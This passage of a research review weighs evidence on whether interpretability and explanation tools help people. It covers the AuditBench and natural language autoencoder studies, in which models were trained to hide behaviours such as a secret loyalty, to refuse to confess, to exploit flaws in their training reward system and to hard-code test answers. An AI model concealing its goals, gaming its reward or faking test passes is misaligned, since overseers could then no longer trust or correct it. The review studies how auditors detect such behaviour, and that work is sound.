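| Estimate the error | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| Estimate the error, with a mismatched account as a control | 45.0 | 47.9 |
| Predict the effect of a changed input | 53.3 | 57.9 |
| Estimate the error after studying five examples | 36.4 | 40.5 |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0 | 98.3 |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0 | 15.0 |

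None of the gains was significant. In the second row, readers given accounts written for a different week scored 45.8 per cent, about the same as with no account. The first two figures in the middle column come from readers with the same information, so a difference of about three points can arise without any account. With 60 test weeks, the study could not rule out modest benefits.

The drop from 30 to 15 per cent was significant. The accounts faithfully described how the false figures had led to the forecast, which apparently made the forecast seem reasonable. An analyst can therefore have a faithful and readable explanation of a prediction that should not be used. It is unknown whether human readers would be misled as often, and Lukassen and colleagues call for tests with people.

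### Searching for a planted behaviour

Auditors often don't know what fault they are looking for. Researchers imitate this by training a language model to have a hidden behaviour and asking investigators to find it. Three of four human teams succeeded in one such exercise, but that result alone does not show how much any one tool helped. More recent experiments compare tools directly, using AI investigators instead of people.

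In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses. With conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. Sparse autoencoders, which listed the internal features active at each point in a text, helped little overall. Activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, did better than conversation alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The most successful tool had an auxiliary model write many varied openings for the target to continue. It provided no explanations, but raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent.

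The results also depended on how the researchers had hidden the behaviour. In one set of models opposed to AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. On models trained more strongly not to confess, tools that read or changed activations made the investigator slightly less successful on average. Sometimes an investigator had the right clue but could not use it. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected answers, the sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding.

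Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) give a more readable clue. One language model describes a single activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of NLAs on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores models' answers during training. This hidden motive led to dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The AI investigator had to find the motive.

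According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), investigators without access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with these descriptions and less than 3 per cent of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The descriptions helped investigators connect the model's odd habits to the motive, but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. When investigators could search only the early training data, which contained documents about the flaws, searching worked well and the descriptions added nothing.

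This is the clearest evidence that explanations of individual activations can help an investigator reach a correct conclusion. However, the size of the benefit depends on a change the researchers made to the grading rules. They gave more credit for evidence from inside the model, which favoured investigators who could read that evidence. The change was reasonable because they had found that the old rules undervalued such evidence. Anthropic calls the exercise a "toy model" of the real problem.

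Behaviour that arises naturally may be harder to explain than behaviour planted deliberately. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked AI predictors whether changing a prompt would alter such natural behaviour. For example, a model misdescribed the range of a programming function, apparently because of the names "max" and "min". Renaming them cut the error from 26 of 30 answers to 1. Activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders did not improve predictions compared with reading the transcript. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. However, when that part of the prompt did cause the behaviour, NLA descriptions explicitly said so in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

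*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a similar weakness. Neither longer training nor the researchers' improved design made the descriptions much more useful for determining whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

### Debugging and appeals

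Defenders of explanations can reply that routine decisions are the wrong test. A fraud analyst has to read an explanation for every transaction, and in the 2022 study real explanations added an average of 12 seconds per transaction, or about 34 hours per 10,000. But a developer who finds one fault can correct it for every future user, so a tool that usually fails may still be worth having if somebody checks the faults it suggests.

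Anthropic's experience gives this reply some support. An early version of its model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Bazzani and Mossing report that such descriptions are now common in audits before a model's release. In these cases researchers were investigating real faults, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether they would have found the data as quickly by other means.

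An explanation may also help a customer appeal against a blocked payment, for example by letting them notice a wrong address that the analyst had no way of checking. None of the experiments in this section gave explanations to the people affected, so they do not count against this use. But explanations do not automatically help with an appeal. In John-Mathews's loan experiment, attributions taught people what had counted against them but did not help them work out how to change their request.

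### What a decisive field trial would need

A decisive trial would use a neural network that professionals already work with, at the real rate of fraud or error. It would randomly assign each analyst's transactions to the score alone, the score with a fake explanation, the score with a single-decision explanation, or the score with similar past transactions and their outcomes. The last condition would test what the fraud analysts said they wanted. Random assignment would also spread the effects of practice evenly across the conditions. Analysts should train with feedback before measurements begin, since those in the 2022 study had little chance to learn when an explanation was worth reading.

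The trial would have to be much larger. It would need about 1,560 fraudulent transactions per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 49 to 54 per cent in the share of fraud caught. At a fraud rate of 15 per cent, that means about 10,400 transactions per condition, or about 41,600 for all four. If each transaction took a minute, three analysts would need about 58 hours each per condition. If the transactions were live, senior staff would also have to investigate a random sample of the rejected ones, because no one can tell from the outcome of a blocked payment whether it was fraudulent.

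Researchers should report the cost of wrong decisions, the analysts' working time and the number of escalations as separate results. In a separate test, they could ask analysts where the model tends to fail, to find out whether the analysts understand it better even if their decisions stay the same.

A separate trial is needed to test whether explanations help developers debug models. Researchers would randomly assign developers to work with or without explanations, both on models with real faults and on models with no known fault. The researchers would count confirmed faults and false alarms per hour of work, and test every repair on inputs the developer had not seen.
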